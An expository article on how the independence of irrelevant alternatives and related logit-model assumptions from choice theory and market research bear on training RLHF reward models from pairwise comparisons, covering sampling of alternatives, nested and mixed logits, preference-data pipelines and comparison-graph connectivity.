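# Independence of irrelevant alternatives in reward modelling: what comparisons of a few sampled responses say about all the others

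## Choice sets, logit models and reward models

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the assumption that the odds of someone picking one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on it in 1959, and economists later used his model to forecast how people travel and what they buy. Developers of language models now use the same mathematics to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to be higher for responses that people prefer. The network learns from raters, each of whom compares a few responses to a prompt. It then scores responses that no rater saw, and those scores are used to train the language model further. Whether comparisons of a few responses can justify scores for all the others depends partly on IIA and partly on two other assumptions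 that are easy to mistake for it.

### A few options out of very many

Market researchers met the problem first. A car buyer could consider thousands of vehicles, too many to compare, and so narrows them to a handful by make or price. This handful is the choice set, the options a person actually chooses among. A conjoint survey imitates this situation by asking respondents to pick one car from a small set of hypothetical ones. The researcher creates these cars by choosing attributes, such as price, brand and engine, giving each a few possible levels (three prices, say), and combining the levels.

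The number of combinations grows quickly. A phone with two brands, three shapes, three sizes and four amounts of memory already has 72 versions. Carson, Louviere and colleagues (1994) review the method in *Experimental Analysis of Choice*. They put the average questionnaire at about seven attributes and four choice sets, with about four alternatives in each, though they had worked on studies with as many as thirty attributes and with up to twenty-eight alternatives in a choice set. If each of seven attributes had four levels, there would be 16,384 possible products, and the average respondent would see at most sixteen of them.

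Researchers can estimate the values of 16,384 products from data on sixteen by assuming that a product's value is the sum of the values of its attribute levels. They then need to learn only what each level contributes to calculate the value of any product, including one that nobody has made yet. With four attributes at three levels each, nine well-chosen products are enough to estimate the separate effects for all 81. This works only if the attributes do not interact. If a small phone appeals only when it is also cheap, and the survey is not designed to estimate that interaction, the estimates are biased and the survey data cannot reveal the bias.

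If every fast car at a dealership is also German and expensive, its sales records can't show which of the three features buyers are paying for, however many cars it sells. In a survey, the researcher can separate the features by offering combinations the dealership doesn't sell, such as a slow, expensive German car.

### Random utility and the logit model

People offered the same options choose differently, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Random utility models handle this by splitting the value of an option into two parts. Write the utility of option i as

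U(i) = s(i) + e(i),

where s(i), the score, is the part common to everyone the analyst cannot tell apart, and e(i) is a random part that varies from one choice to another. The person picks the option with the highest total. Psychologists have tended to regard the randomness as real, something in the act of choosing. Daniel McFadden, the economist whose work on these models won a Nobel prize in 2000, placed it in the analyst's ignorance: each person knows what they want, and the analyst sees only some of the reasons. In a recollection in Access Magazine, McFadden describes starting from a population with varied tastes, in which a change in cost tips some people and not others from one alternative to the next. The equations come out the same on either reading.

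To get probabilities, the analyst has to say how the random parts behave. McFadden's derivation, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) sets out, gives each option an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that option i has the highest total in a choice set C is then

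P(i | C) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j)), with the sum running over every option j in C.

In the logit model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. Three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have exponentials of about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so people choose them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Adding the same constant to all three scores multiplies each exponential by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. The size of those differences also reflects how noisy the choices are. In the Academy's version, a further parameter multiplies every score, and as it grows the choices become more predictable, until everyone takes the option with the highest score. A wide gap may therefore mean that people like one option much more, or that they like it slightly more and choose it very consistently.

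With two options, A and B, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

A score gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. For a full ranking, the Plackett–Luce model applies the logit repeatedly, each time to the options not yet ranked. The probability of ranking the three options above in the order of their scores is the probability that the top one wins among all three, 0.67, times the probability that the second beats the third, 0.73, or about 0.49. Market researchers call this the "exploded logit", and Carson and colleagues warned that it produces particularly noisy data.

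### Independence of irrelevant alternatives and the product rule

Luce's condition concerns two options, i and j, that appear together in two different choice sets, C and D. It requires that

P(i | C) / P(j | C) = P(i | D) / P(j | D).

The logit satisfies it automatically. Dividing one logit probability by another, the sum in the denominator cancels:

P(i | C) / P(j | C) = [exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(k))] ÷ [exp(s(j)) / Σ exp(s(k))]

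= exp(s(i) − s(j)).

The second line does not depend on the other options in C, so the logit implies IIA. Luce showed that IIA also implies the logit. Suppose there are finitely many options, every option has some chance of being chosen from every set that contains it, and IIA holds throughout. Let v(i) be the probability of choosing i when all the options are on offer. By IIA, the odds between i and j in any smaller set are v(i)/v(j). Since the probabilities in that set must add up to one, P(i | C) is v(i) divided by the sum of the v's in C. This is a logit in which the score of each option i is log v(i). So for choice probabilities over all possible sets, assuming IIA is equivalent to assuming a logit with one score per option.

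Sawtooth Software's *The Red-Bus/Blue-Bus Problem* explains what the property means in market research: a product that improves takes share from its rivals in proportion to what they had. If three products hold 50, 30 and 20% of a market and the smallest grows to 36%, the others must fall to 40 and 24%, still in the ratio of five to three. It makes no difference which of them the improved product resembles. The property is also useful because it lets an analyst estimate the model from a sample of the alternatives.

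A second consequence of the logit needs only pairs. Since the odds of A over C are exp(s(A) − s(C)), and since s(A) − s(C) is the sum of s(A) − s(B) and s(B) − s(C),

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

Under the product rule, if people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, they should prefer A to C by six to one, or about 86% of the time. If they choose A over C only 60% of the time, no assignment of scores will reproduce all three results.

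A dataset of pairs can directly test the product rule but not IIA. Testing IIA means comparing the odds of A over B in different choice sets, and only one set of two contains both A and B. A failure of the product rule is still indirect evidence against IIA. The odds inside any single set of three always multiply correctly, so if the odds from the separate pairs do not, at least one pair must have different odds when its members appear in the set of three. But a dataset of pairs can obey the product rule perfectly while IIA fails badly in larger sets. Theorists have long treated the two conditions separately for this reason. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that the classical results use Luce's axiom where all choice sets are available and the product rule where choices are between pairs, and that real datasets usually contain neither every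 set nor every pair.

### The red bus and the blue bus

In the standard counterexample to IIA, half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the car should keep its 1/2 share and the two buses should get 1/4 each. The logit model instead predicts 1/3 for each of the three options. The car and the blue bus had equal shares, so they have equal scores, and the red bus has the same score because it is otherwise identical to the blue one. With buses in nine colours, the model would predict that only a tenth of commuters drive.

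The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and Blavatskyy (2023) describes it as showing that substitution between similar options violates the principle on which Luce's model rests. In the example, adding the red bus raises the odds of car against blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1. Yet the commuters split evenly between the two options in every pair, so the product rule holds exactly. Luce's model would therefore fit their pairwise choices perfectly but give the wrong probabilities when all three options are available.

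*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) gives a variant that is a stronger counterexample to the logit, because even the order of the options changes when more are offered. People choosing between a train and any one of three near-identical buses pick the bus 60% of the time. When all four are offered, each bus gets 20% and the train gets 40%, so the train becomes the most popular option even though it loses to each bus in a pair. A logit fitted to the pairs would give each bus about 27% and the train about 18%.

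The logit fails here because it treats the random parts of utility as independent. A commuter who happens to like buses likes both the red one and the blue one, so e(red) and e(blue) should rise and fall together. The logit instead draws e(red) separately, so adding the red bus raises the predicted share of commuters who ride. Pooling different people is enough to produce the problem. Suppose half the commuters always drive and the other half always ride, picking a bus by tossing a coin. A logit can describe each group as closely as one likes, but the population as a whole violates IIA. Carson and colleagues therefore list a fuller description of the measured part of utility among the remedies. An analyst who knew which commuters disliked driving could include that in the scores, which would leave less shared variation in the random parts.

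IIA can fail for reasons other than similarity. Experimenters have found that a badly priced decoy can make the option beside it more attractive. IIA can also fail when people choose reasonably. In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest will not take the last apple from a basket but will take one when there are others, so adding a second apple changes the choice between taking the first and taking none. The second apple carries information about the situation. Similarly, a rater's preference between two responses could reasonably change when a third contains a fact that exposes an error in one of them.

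### Arrow's condition of the same name

The economist Kenneth Arrow used "independence of irrelevant alternatives" in 1951 for a different requirement, which applies to rules for combining many people's rankings into a group ranking. Under Arrow's condition, whether the group ranks A above B may depend only on how each member ranks A against B. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, such a rule can meet this condition and a few other mild requirements only if one person dictates the result.

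Suppose five voters use a rule that gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, so B wins by seven points to A's six. If the last two voters instead rank B, A, C, then A wins by eight points to seven, even though no one has changed their mind about A and B. This violates Arrow's condition. The example has a fixed list of options and no probabilities, whereas Luce's condition is about how the odds of a choice respond when the list changes, and a single person choosing repeatedly can satisfy or violate it. Arrow's condition also has some use in reward modelling, since developers merge the judgements of many raters into one score, but from here on IIA means Luce's condition.

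### From products to responses

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's judgements to adjust a language model that has already learned to imitate text. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model on those choices to score any response to a given prompt, then tune the language model towards high-scoring responses.

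Training the reward model is logit estimation with a neural network in place of a short list of attribute values. For each recorded choice, the network scores the responses in the choice set, and the logit formula turns the scores into probabilities. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the response the rater chose, and training adjusts the network to make the total loss small. For a pair of responses, the loss is 0.69 if their scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. Choices to which the network assigned a low probability affect the scores most, while those to which it already assigned a high probability hardly affect them.

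The loss depends only on score differences within a choice set, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change how well the model fits raters' choices. An answer to a tax question that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 1.

Developers tune the language model to raise the average score of its responses while limiting how far it drifts from the original model. They subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the original's. A coefficient sets how heavily the penalty counts. Without the penalty, tuning could push the model towards whatever text scores highest, however odd.

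The correspondence with market research is close:

| Market research | Reward modelling |
|---|---|
| Product | Response |
| Attributes and their levels | Features of the text, such as length, tone and accuracy |
| Respondent | Rater, either a person or another model |
| Choice set in the survey | The few responses shown together for one prompt |
| Market of possible products | Response space: every response that could be given |
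| Forecast of market shares | Score that guides the tuning of the language model |

The analogy with a conjoint survey is weakest for the attributes. A market researcher lists the attributes in advance and varies them separately. A response comes with no such list, and its features are bundled in whatever way the language model that wrote it tends to combine them, so the network has to learn which ones raters care about. Xu and colleagues mention a version closest to the conjoint survey, in which the score is a weighted sum over an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text. A general neural network has no comparable restriction on how features may combine.

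The spaces also differ enormously in size. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments can produce about 10^470 different sequences of 100 items. A comparison between two responses provides at most one bit of information, and Xu and colleagues observe that fewer than a hundred thousand bits have been enough to make models much more useful and safer. So the method works to some degree, and the network must be generalising from very little information.

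Duplicates are much more common in text than in transport, because almost any response has others that differ from it only by a synonym. Xu and colleagues give the example of three guesses at someone's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are evenly divided between the two animals, adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should leave the probability of "dog" at 1/2, but the logit model lowers it to 1/3. They conclude that human preferences over text do not satisfy IIA, even though current RLHF algorithms rely on models that assume it.

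### Three separate questions

Someone who wants to know whether to trust a reward model's scores has three things to ask.

IIA says that the odds of a rater choosing one response over another don't depend on which other responses are on the screen. Testing this requires choice sets that show the same two responses alongside different alternatives. Pairwise comparisons can't test it, as the commuter example shows.

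Pairwise comparisons can test whether one number per response accounts for the choices in all the pairs, and three pairs can be enough to show that it doesn't. Raters might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is friendlier, and C to A because it is half the length. No scores can then put each winner above its loser, whatever other responses are shown. If IIA held in every choice set, one number per response would have to account for all the pairs, but finding that it does is no evidence that IIA holds.

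Even if raters satisfied IIA perfectly, a reward model's scores might not carry over to text unlike the text they compared. Suppose that every response they saw was under 300 words and that, within that range, they preferred longer ones. One network might learn that longer is always better, and another that the benefit stops at 300 words. Both would fit the recorded choices equally well but give very different scores to a response of 3,000 words.

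## What IIA permits: estimating from a sample of the alternatives

IIA describes commuters poorly, but it makes a logit much easier to fit when there are many alternatives. To fit a logit to people's choices of home, an analyst would normally need a score for every home each household could have bought, because the denominator of the formula sums over all of them. A large city may have hundreds of thousands. *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (McFadden, 1978) showed that the analyst can instead fit the model to the home each household chose and a few that it did not. If the logit is the right model, the estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as the number of households grows, even with a single rejected home per household.

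A reward model also learns from a few options out of an enormous number. The derivation of McFadden's theorem shows why the theorem only partly justifies this.

### The correction term

A household chooses home i from the full choice set C. The analyst then keeps a small subset D, which always includes i and is selected by a rule that usually involves chance. The probability that the rule produces D when the household chose i is π(D | i).

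Many households will end up with the same D. Let Q(i | D) be the fraction of them that chose i. This may differ from P(i | D), the probability that a household offered only D would pick i. By Bayes' rule,

Q(i | D) = π(D | i) P(i | C) / Σ π(D | j) P(j | C), where the sum is over every j in D.

The sum can stop at the members of D because a household that chose some other home would have that home in its set. So far the argument holds for any choice model. The logit comes in at the next step. Each P(j | C) is exp(s(j)) divided by the same enormous sum, which cancels:

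Q(i | D) = exp(s(i) + ln π(D | i)) / Σ exp(s(j) + ln π(D | j)).

This is a logit over D alone, using each home's score plus the log of the probability of drawing D if that home had been the choice. The analyst designed the drawing rule and so can calculate this correction.

The correction is often unnecessary. Suppose the analyst keeps the chosen home and draws one other at random from the remaining J − 1. Then π(D | i) is 1/(J − 1) whichever of the two homes the household chose, so the correction cancels. McFadden calls this uniform conditioning. In the earlier example, people chose the three options 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, so of 1,000 people, about 665 choose the first and 245 the second. If the analyst pairs each person's choice with one of the other two options at random, about 333 of the first group and 122 of the second get the pair containing the first and second options. The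 first option is the chosen one in 73% of these pairs, as the logit predicts for people offered only those two options.

Other sampling rules do need the correction. Suppose one town has 1,000 homes and another has 10, all equally attractive. About 99% of households will buy in the large town, simply because most of the homes are there. If the analyst pairs each chosen home with one drawn at random from the other town, the large-town home wins 99% of the pairs, and an uncorrected logit would rate large-town homes 4.6 points higher. But a given pair has a 1 in 10 chance of being drawn when the household chose the large-town home and a 1 in 1,000 chance when it chose the other. The logs of those two probabilities also differ by 4.6, so the corrected gap is zero. McFadden notes that an analyst can skip the correction by giving each town its own constant, which absorbs the 4.6, but must then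 avoid reading that constant as the town's appeal.

The theorem requires the drawing rule to meet one condition, which McFadden calls positive conditioning. If D can be drawn when the household chose i, it must also be possible to draw D when the household chose any other member of D. A rule that adds only homes more expensive than the chosen one breaks this condition. The chosen home would then be the cheapest in every sampled set, whatever households thought about price, and the correction would involve the log of zero.

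### How many alternatives are enough

Consistency describes what happens with unlimited data. To see what happens with less, Nerella and Bhat (2004), in *A Numerical Analysis of the Effect of Sampling of Alternatives*, simulated 750 people choosing among 200 options with five attributes. They compared the weights estimated from random samples of the options with those estimated from all 200. They did the same for a mixed logit, in which each person follows a logit with their own attribute weights. The table gives the average percentage error in the weights.

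| Options kept, out of 200 | Logit | Mixed logit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 24.6% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 14.8% |
| 25 | 2.9% | 10.0% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

Nerella and Bhat recommend keeping at least an eighth of the options for a logit, and preferably a quarter. For a mixed logit they recommend at least a quarter and preferably half. They offer these fractions as guidance rather than rules, and the fractions may not carry over to much larger sets, because at these small sizes the number of options kept seems to matter more than the share. When they halved the full set from 200 options to 100, keeping five gave an error of 6.9% for the logit and keeping ten gave 5.2%. Both errors were slightly higher than when they kept the same numbers from 200, even though the fractions had doubled.

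The choice of which options to keep also matters. The analyst learns almost nothing from a household's rejection of a home it would never have considered. Lemp and Kockelman (2012), in *Strategic Sampling for Large Choice Sets in Estimation and Application*, therefore start with a random sample, fit a rough model, and then draw a second sample in which likelier options appear more often, using McFadden's correction to compensate. In most of their logit simulations, this cut the error in the estimated weights by 40 to 80%, and repeating the process brought no further gain. They judge that sampling about 5% of 500 options, or 2% of 2,000, would give precise results. Their simulations probably overstate the method's benefit, because they made 50 options more attractive than the rest, which left a small group of serious contenders to find. The gains also shrank when choices were noisier.

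### The buses again

When commuters can choose between a car, a red bus and a blue bus, half drive and a quarter take each bus. If an analyst keeps each commuter's choice and one of the other two options, picked at random, half of the drivers, or 25% of all commuters, are assigned the red bus as their other option. Half of the red bus riders, or 12.5% of all commuters, are assigned the car. So among commuters whose pair is car and red bus, drivers outnumber red bus riders by two to one. But if the blue bus stopped running, commuters would split evenly between the car and the red bus.

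Bayes' rule still holds here, and the sampled pairs correctly reproduce the odds between car and red bus among people who were choosing from all three options. The mistake is to assume the same odds hold in any set containing both, which only IIA allows.

In the same paper McFadden describes a family of models that can handle the example. One member, the nested logit, puts similar options in a group, or nest, and has a parameter σ for how similar they are. With the two buses in a nest, the probability of driving is

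P(car) = exp(s(car)) / {exp(s(car)) + [exp(s(red)/(1 − σ)) + exp(s(blue)/(1 − σ))]^(1 − σ)}.

If the three scores are equal, this comes to 1/(1 + 2^(1 − σ)). It equals 1/3 at σ = 0, as in the ordinary logit, is about 41% at σ = 0.5, and approaches the correct 1/2 as σ approaches 1. With only one bus running, it is 1/2 for any σ.

Homes, like buses, can resemble each other. McFadden reports that Steven Lerman's study of where people chose to live in Washington, D.C., implies a σ of about 0.5 for homes in the same census tract, with a standard error of about 0.09. On that evidence, the housing market for which McFadden devised the shortcut does not satisfy IIA, which the shortcut requires.

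### Corrections for nested and mixed logits

In a nested logit, the odds between the car and the red bus depend on the sum in square brackets, which covers every member of the nest, so an analyst who has discarded the blue bus can't compute it. Guevara and Ben-Akiva, in *Sampling of Alternatives in Multivariate Extreme Value (MEV) Models*, estimate the sum from the options that remain. They weight each option by the inverse of its chance of selection, so if the analyst draws 5 options at random from a nest of 1,000, each gets a weight of 200. The model still needs McFadden's correction as well.

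They tested the method on 2,000 simulated choices among 1,005 options, with 5 in one nest and 1,000 in the other. When they kept 5 options from each nest and used only McFadden's correction, they estimated a weight of 2.57, when the true value was 1. When they also corrected the nest sums, the estimates ranged from 0.74 to 1.13, depending on how they calculated the selection chances. The two methods they recommend gave 0.93 and 0.94. They still got 0.94 from a sample of five after enlarging the second nest to a million options, which is further evidence that a sample's size shouldn't be judged as a fraction of the options. In other simulations, though, the number of options they needed ranged from about 25 to more than 100, depending on the distribution of the attributes.

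The result was less clear on real data from 63 households choosing among 11,501 homes around Lisbon. Fitting the nested model to all the homes gave a basic weight on price of −4.4. With ten homes sampled per household, the uncorrected estimate was −3.1 and the corrected one was −5.4, which is only slightly closer to −4.4. All three estimates are imprecise because there were so few households.

A mixed logit fails for a different reason. Its choice probabilities are averages of many logits, one for each set of tastes, and each logit has its own denominator, so the denominators don't cancel. Guevara and Ben-Akiva (2013), in *Sampling of alternatives in Logit Mixture models*, also proposed a correction for this. Dekker, Bansal and Huo (2025), in *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives*, explain that it gives each set of tastes an extra weight, equal to the probability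 that a person with those tastes ends up with the sampled set D, divided by the same probability for the population as a whole.

The bus example shows what the weight does. In the earlier population, half of commuters always drive and half always ride. A driver has a 1/2 chance of getting the pair of car and red bus. A rider has only a 1/4 chance, since the rider must first pick the red bus and then draw the car. The population average is 3/8, so drivers get a weight of 4/3 and riders 2/3. Without the weights, a model with the correct share of drivers would predict that the car is chosen in half of these pairs. With them, it predicts 1/2 × 4/3 = 2/3, which matches the sampled data. The model can then fit those data and still forecast correctly that half of commuters would drive if the blue bus were withdrawn.

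Analysts often leave these weights out, and in many simulations this does little harm. Dekker and colleagues repeated one of Guevara and Ben-Akiva's experiments, in which the analyst kept five of 1,000 options. The estimated average taste was 0.03 below its true value of 1.5, and the estimated spread across people was 0.11 below its true value of 0.8. But according to Guevara and Ben-Akiva's review of earlier work, sampling may cause severe errors in mixed logits that make particular options rise and fall together, as the two buses do.

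Dekker and colleagues also argue that Bayesian estimation removes the theoretical need for the weights. It estimates each person's tastes separately, and given those tastes, the person's choices follow an ordinary logit. In their simulations, however, Bayesian and conventional estimates had similar errors, and 10 options out of 50 were too few for either method.

Some models need a correction even when no options are similar. Guevara, Chorus and Ben-Akiva developed one for random regret models, in which an option's value depends on how it compares with all the others, so discarding one option changes the values of the rest.

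### Choosing from a small set

The households in McFadden's problem chose from the whole market, and the analyst reduced the set of options afterwards. A developer training a reward model draws the responses first, and the rater chooses only from those. As Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) state in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, the choice set in learning from comparisons is the set of things the person is comparing.

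The developer therefore needs no sampling correction. The rater chose from D, so the relevant probability is P(i | D), which is what the usual loss contains. The sampling method can strongly favour some responses over others, because D is drawn before the rater chooses and so the probability of drawing it cannot depend on the choice.

The table uses the bus example to compare a logit fitted to commuters who were offered only two options with one fitted to pairs that an analyst made from choices among all three.

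| Share of commuters who drive | Logit fitted to pairs people were offered | Logit fitted to cut-down pairs | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and red bus running | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Car and both buses running | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each model is accurate only for the kind of choice that produced its data. Ordinary comparisons of two responses belong in the first column, so if raters violate IIA, the errors appear when someone uses the scores to predict choices from larger sets.

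A developer can also end up in the second column. Suppose raters pick the best of eight responses, and the developer saves computation by storing each winner with one random loser. This is McFadden's procedure, and it relies on IIA. If several of the eight are near-copies of one another, they split the votes of the raters who like them, and the stored pairs will make a response unlike them look better than it would in a direct comparison. Storing the winner with whichever loser an older reward model scored lowest would be worse, because it breaks positive conditioning. The response with the lowest score of all could still win among the eight, but in most of the possible pairs that contain it, it could only be the loser.

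Scoring a response that no rater saw requires something besides IIA. In the housing study, as in a conjoint survey, the weights on attributes make this possible. If each home instead had a separate score unrelated to its attributes, we could not estimate the score of a home that no household bought and no sample included. IIA would not help, because it concerns the odds between options whose scores are already known.

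A reward model also learns a function of the text and, like a survey, can miss interactions. If raters value a warm tone only when the user is upset, a model that can't represent this will give warmth some average value. More comparisons will make the estimate of that average more precise without correcting the error.

For the data to reveal whether raters like a feature, that feature also has to vary within choice sets, because the loss depends only on score differences within a set. If raters see two formal responses to every legal question and two chatty ones to every casual question, formality varies a great deal across the dataset, but no comparison tests it, however large the sample. McFadden's theorem does not address how far a fitted function holds for text unlike the sampled text.

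### When the assumed choice set is wrong

Some kinds of feedback don't come with a list of options. A person who demonstrates a task has chosen from everything they could have done, and a learning system has to guess what that includes. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

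Freedman and colleagues studied such errors in small simulated worlds where a robot crosses a grid containing lava. A simulated person picks the best route from one set of routes. The robot sees only the chosen route, assumes that the person followed a logit model over a different set, and infers how much the person minds lava and delay. They measured the effect of the error as regret, which is how much worse the robot then performs, by the person's true preferences, than if it had known the real set.

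The median regret was zero in every category of error examined, so a wrong set often did no damage. Mean regret varied much more. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's routes plus a better one that the person did not have, and 2.06 when the set included such a route but lacked some of the person's real alternatives. A few disastrous cases account for much of the second figure. In those cases, the person chose the less bad of two poor routes, and every other route in the robot's set was better than the chosen one. The robot could explain the choice only by inferring that the person wanted a long trip through lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

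Freedman and colleagues also prove that errors can cancel. If the person would choose the same route from either set, and the first set is as likely to be mistaken for the second as the second for the first, expected regret is zero because any harm from one mistake matches a gain from the other. They suggest leaning towards assuming a large set, which makes the worst cases less likely. This would not have helped in the peanut example, where the assumed set was already too large. The experiments used simulated people and mostly random sets, so the effects may differ in size with real feedback.

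Comparisons of responses avoid most of this trouble because the developer knows which responses were on the screen, though not which ones the rater read. If a rater skims two of four long answers and ignores the others, the loss still treats the ignored answers as considered and rejected. If the ignored answers tend to be the longest, the reward model will learn that raters dislike length, much as the robot learned that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

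## Drawing the responses to be compared

A language model writes the responses that raters compare, so a developer can't specify them as exactly as the designer of a conjoint survey can specify a slow, expensive German car. The developer can only decide which models to use, how many responses they write to each prompt, how much randomness they use, and which of the responses the raters compare.

### Current practice

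OpenAI set an early pattern with InstructGPT in 2022. Its raters ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and the reward model trained on every pair in the ranking (6 pairs for four responses, 36 for nine). Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone now trains on pairs, and that collecting such data well is the most opaque part of turning a raw language model into a finished one. Very few developers publish both their human comparisons and how they collected them. The best-documented pipelines are open projects, most of which replace the human raters with another language model, called a judge.

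Many open projects also skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fits the Bradley–Terry model to pairs in the usual way, but it defines the score of a response y as

s(y) = β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the language model in training gives to the response, π₀(y) is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a constant. Training the scores therefore trains the language model directly, and DPO raises the same questions about sampling as a reward model does.

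The Allen Institute for AI describes one such pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025). The chat version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 260,000 pairs of responses. For nearly half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one. These labels were based on model size, without anyone comparing the two responses. For a similar number of pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, according to the breakdown in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *EngGPT2* (2026) also describes pairs made with the same two Qwen models.

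The Swiss project described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) drew responses more widely, having twenty-four models each answer every prompt once. For each prompt, the developers paired the responses that a judge scored highest and lowest. They set the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely next word, to 1.0, so that each model sampled in proportion to its own probabilities. The larger Apertus model trained on these pairs and on online pairs, whose responses the model writes during its own training. The smaller model trained only on online pairs. Each run covered about 243,000 prompts.

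For a conventional reward model, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports 82,000 pairs, including 50,000 from NVIDIA's public HelpSteer datasets. Smaller projects often mix models and temperatures on purpose. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) collects five responses per prompt from four models, at temperatures from 0.25 for the strongest model to 1.0. A practical guide, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), recommends four to eight responses from several models at several temperatures, because comparisons between similar responses provide little information.

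### The comparison graph

The comparison graph has a point for every response and a line between any two that a rater has compared. If each response has a separate score, these comparisons are the only source of information about the scores. Comparing A with B and B with C also gives information about A relative to C, through the product rule. If no chain of lines connects two responses, the gap between their scores could be anything.

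On a chatbot leaderboard the points are whole language models, and the graph is dense. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a leaderboard with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling a response usually appears in only one choice set, so the graph consists of disconnected fragments. If each choice set is a pair, N responses give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. In the dataset that *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes, most of the 2,243 prompts have one accepted response and two or three rejected ones, so a typical fragment is a small star in which the accepted response is linked to each rejected one.

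Suppose one prompt asks for a definition of inflation and another for a bedtime story. For each prompt, raters compare every pair among three responses.

| Prompt | Response | Examples given | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Definition | B | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Definition | C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Story | D | 0 | 300 | 2 |
| Story | E | 0 | 200 | 1 |
| Story | F | 0 | 100 | 0 |

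Raters choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%, and they choose among D, E and F in the same proportions. The scores in the table reproduce all six results. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 for the stories would reproduce them equally well, because raters never compare a story with a definition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a proof that the scores for each prompt contain their own arbitrary constant. These constants do no harm in tuning, where the language model chooses among responses to one prompt at a time. But a developer who used the scores to pick the best thousand answers from a whole dataset would be selecting partly by the constants.

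A new response, G, is a 300-word definition of inflation with no examples, and no rater has compared it with anything. Under IIA, the odds of A over B stay at about 2.7 to 1 when G joins the choice set, whatever G's score is. A network that awards one point per example and one point per hundred words fits all six comparisons and predicts that raters would choose G over C 88% of the time. It can only have learned the effect of length from the stories, since the three definitions were equally long. Another network might reward length in stories and penalise it in definitions, which would fit the six comparisons equally well but predict that raters would choose G over C 12% of the time.

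So information passes from one fragment of the graph to another through the features that the network uses for both, and IIA doesn't determine which features those should be. Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model's score gaps converge to the true ones, but they assume that the true score is a smooth function of an embedding and that the comparisons cover the embedding space well enough. The smoothness assumption relates the scores of responses in different fragments, as the lines between models do on a leaderboard.

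They also propose joining the fragments directly by asking raters to compare responses to different prompts. In their simulations with 40,000 comparisons, this produced better reward models, particularly when the responses to each prompt were similar. However, the simulated rater was itself a reward model, which can score any response. If it was trained on comparisons within prompts, its preference for a story over a definition would partly reflect arbitrary constants. It is also unclear what a human rater would mean by such a preference.

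### Connectivity and margin

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how firmly a set of comparisons pins down the scores for a given family of networks. Take two score functions, f and g, that the family can represent. They may disagree about the gaps in the pairs that raters compared, and they may disagree about the responses on which the developer will test the model. The connectivity λ is the smallest possible value, over every choice of f and g, of

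[average of (gap under f − gap under g)² over compared pairs] / [variance of f − g among test responses to the same prompt].

In the example, the two networks agree on all six compared pairs but disagree about G, so the numerator and λ are both zero. If the family contained only networks that treat length the same way for every prompt, the same data would give a positive λ. When every response has its own score, λ reduces to a standard measure of how well connected a graph is, which is zero for a disconnected graph.

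The other quantity is the margin, the true score gap between two responses. A model can misjudge a wide gap considerably and still put the two responses in the right order. If the true score function belongs to the family, then with high probability

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k²λ)

for any positive k. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly, D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the family and shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

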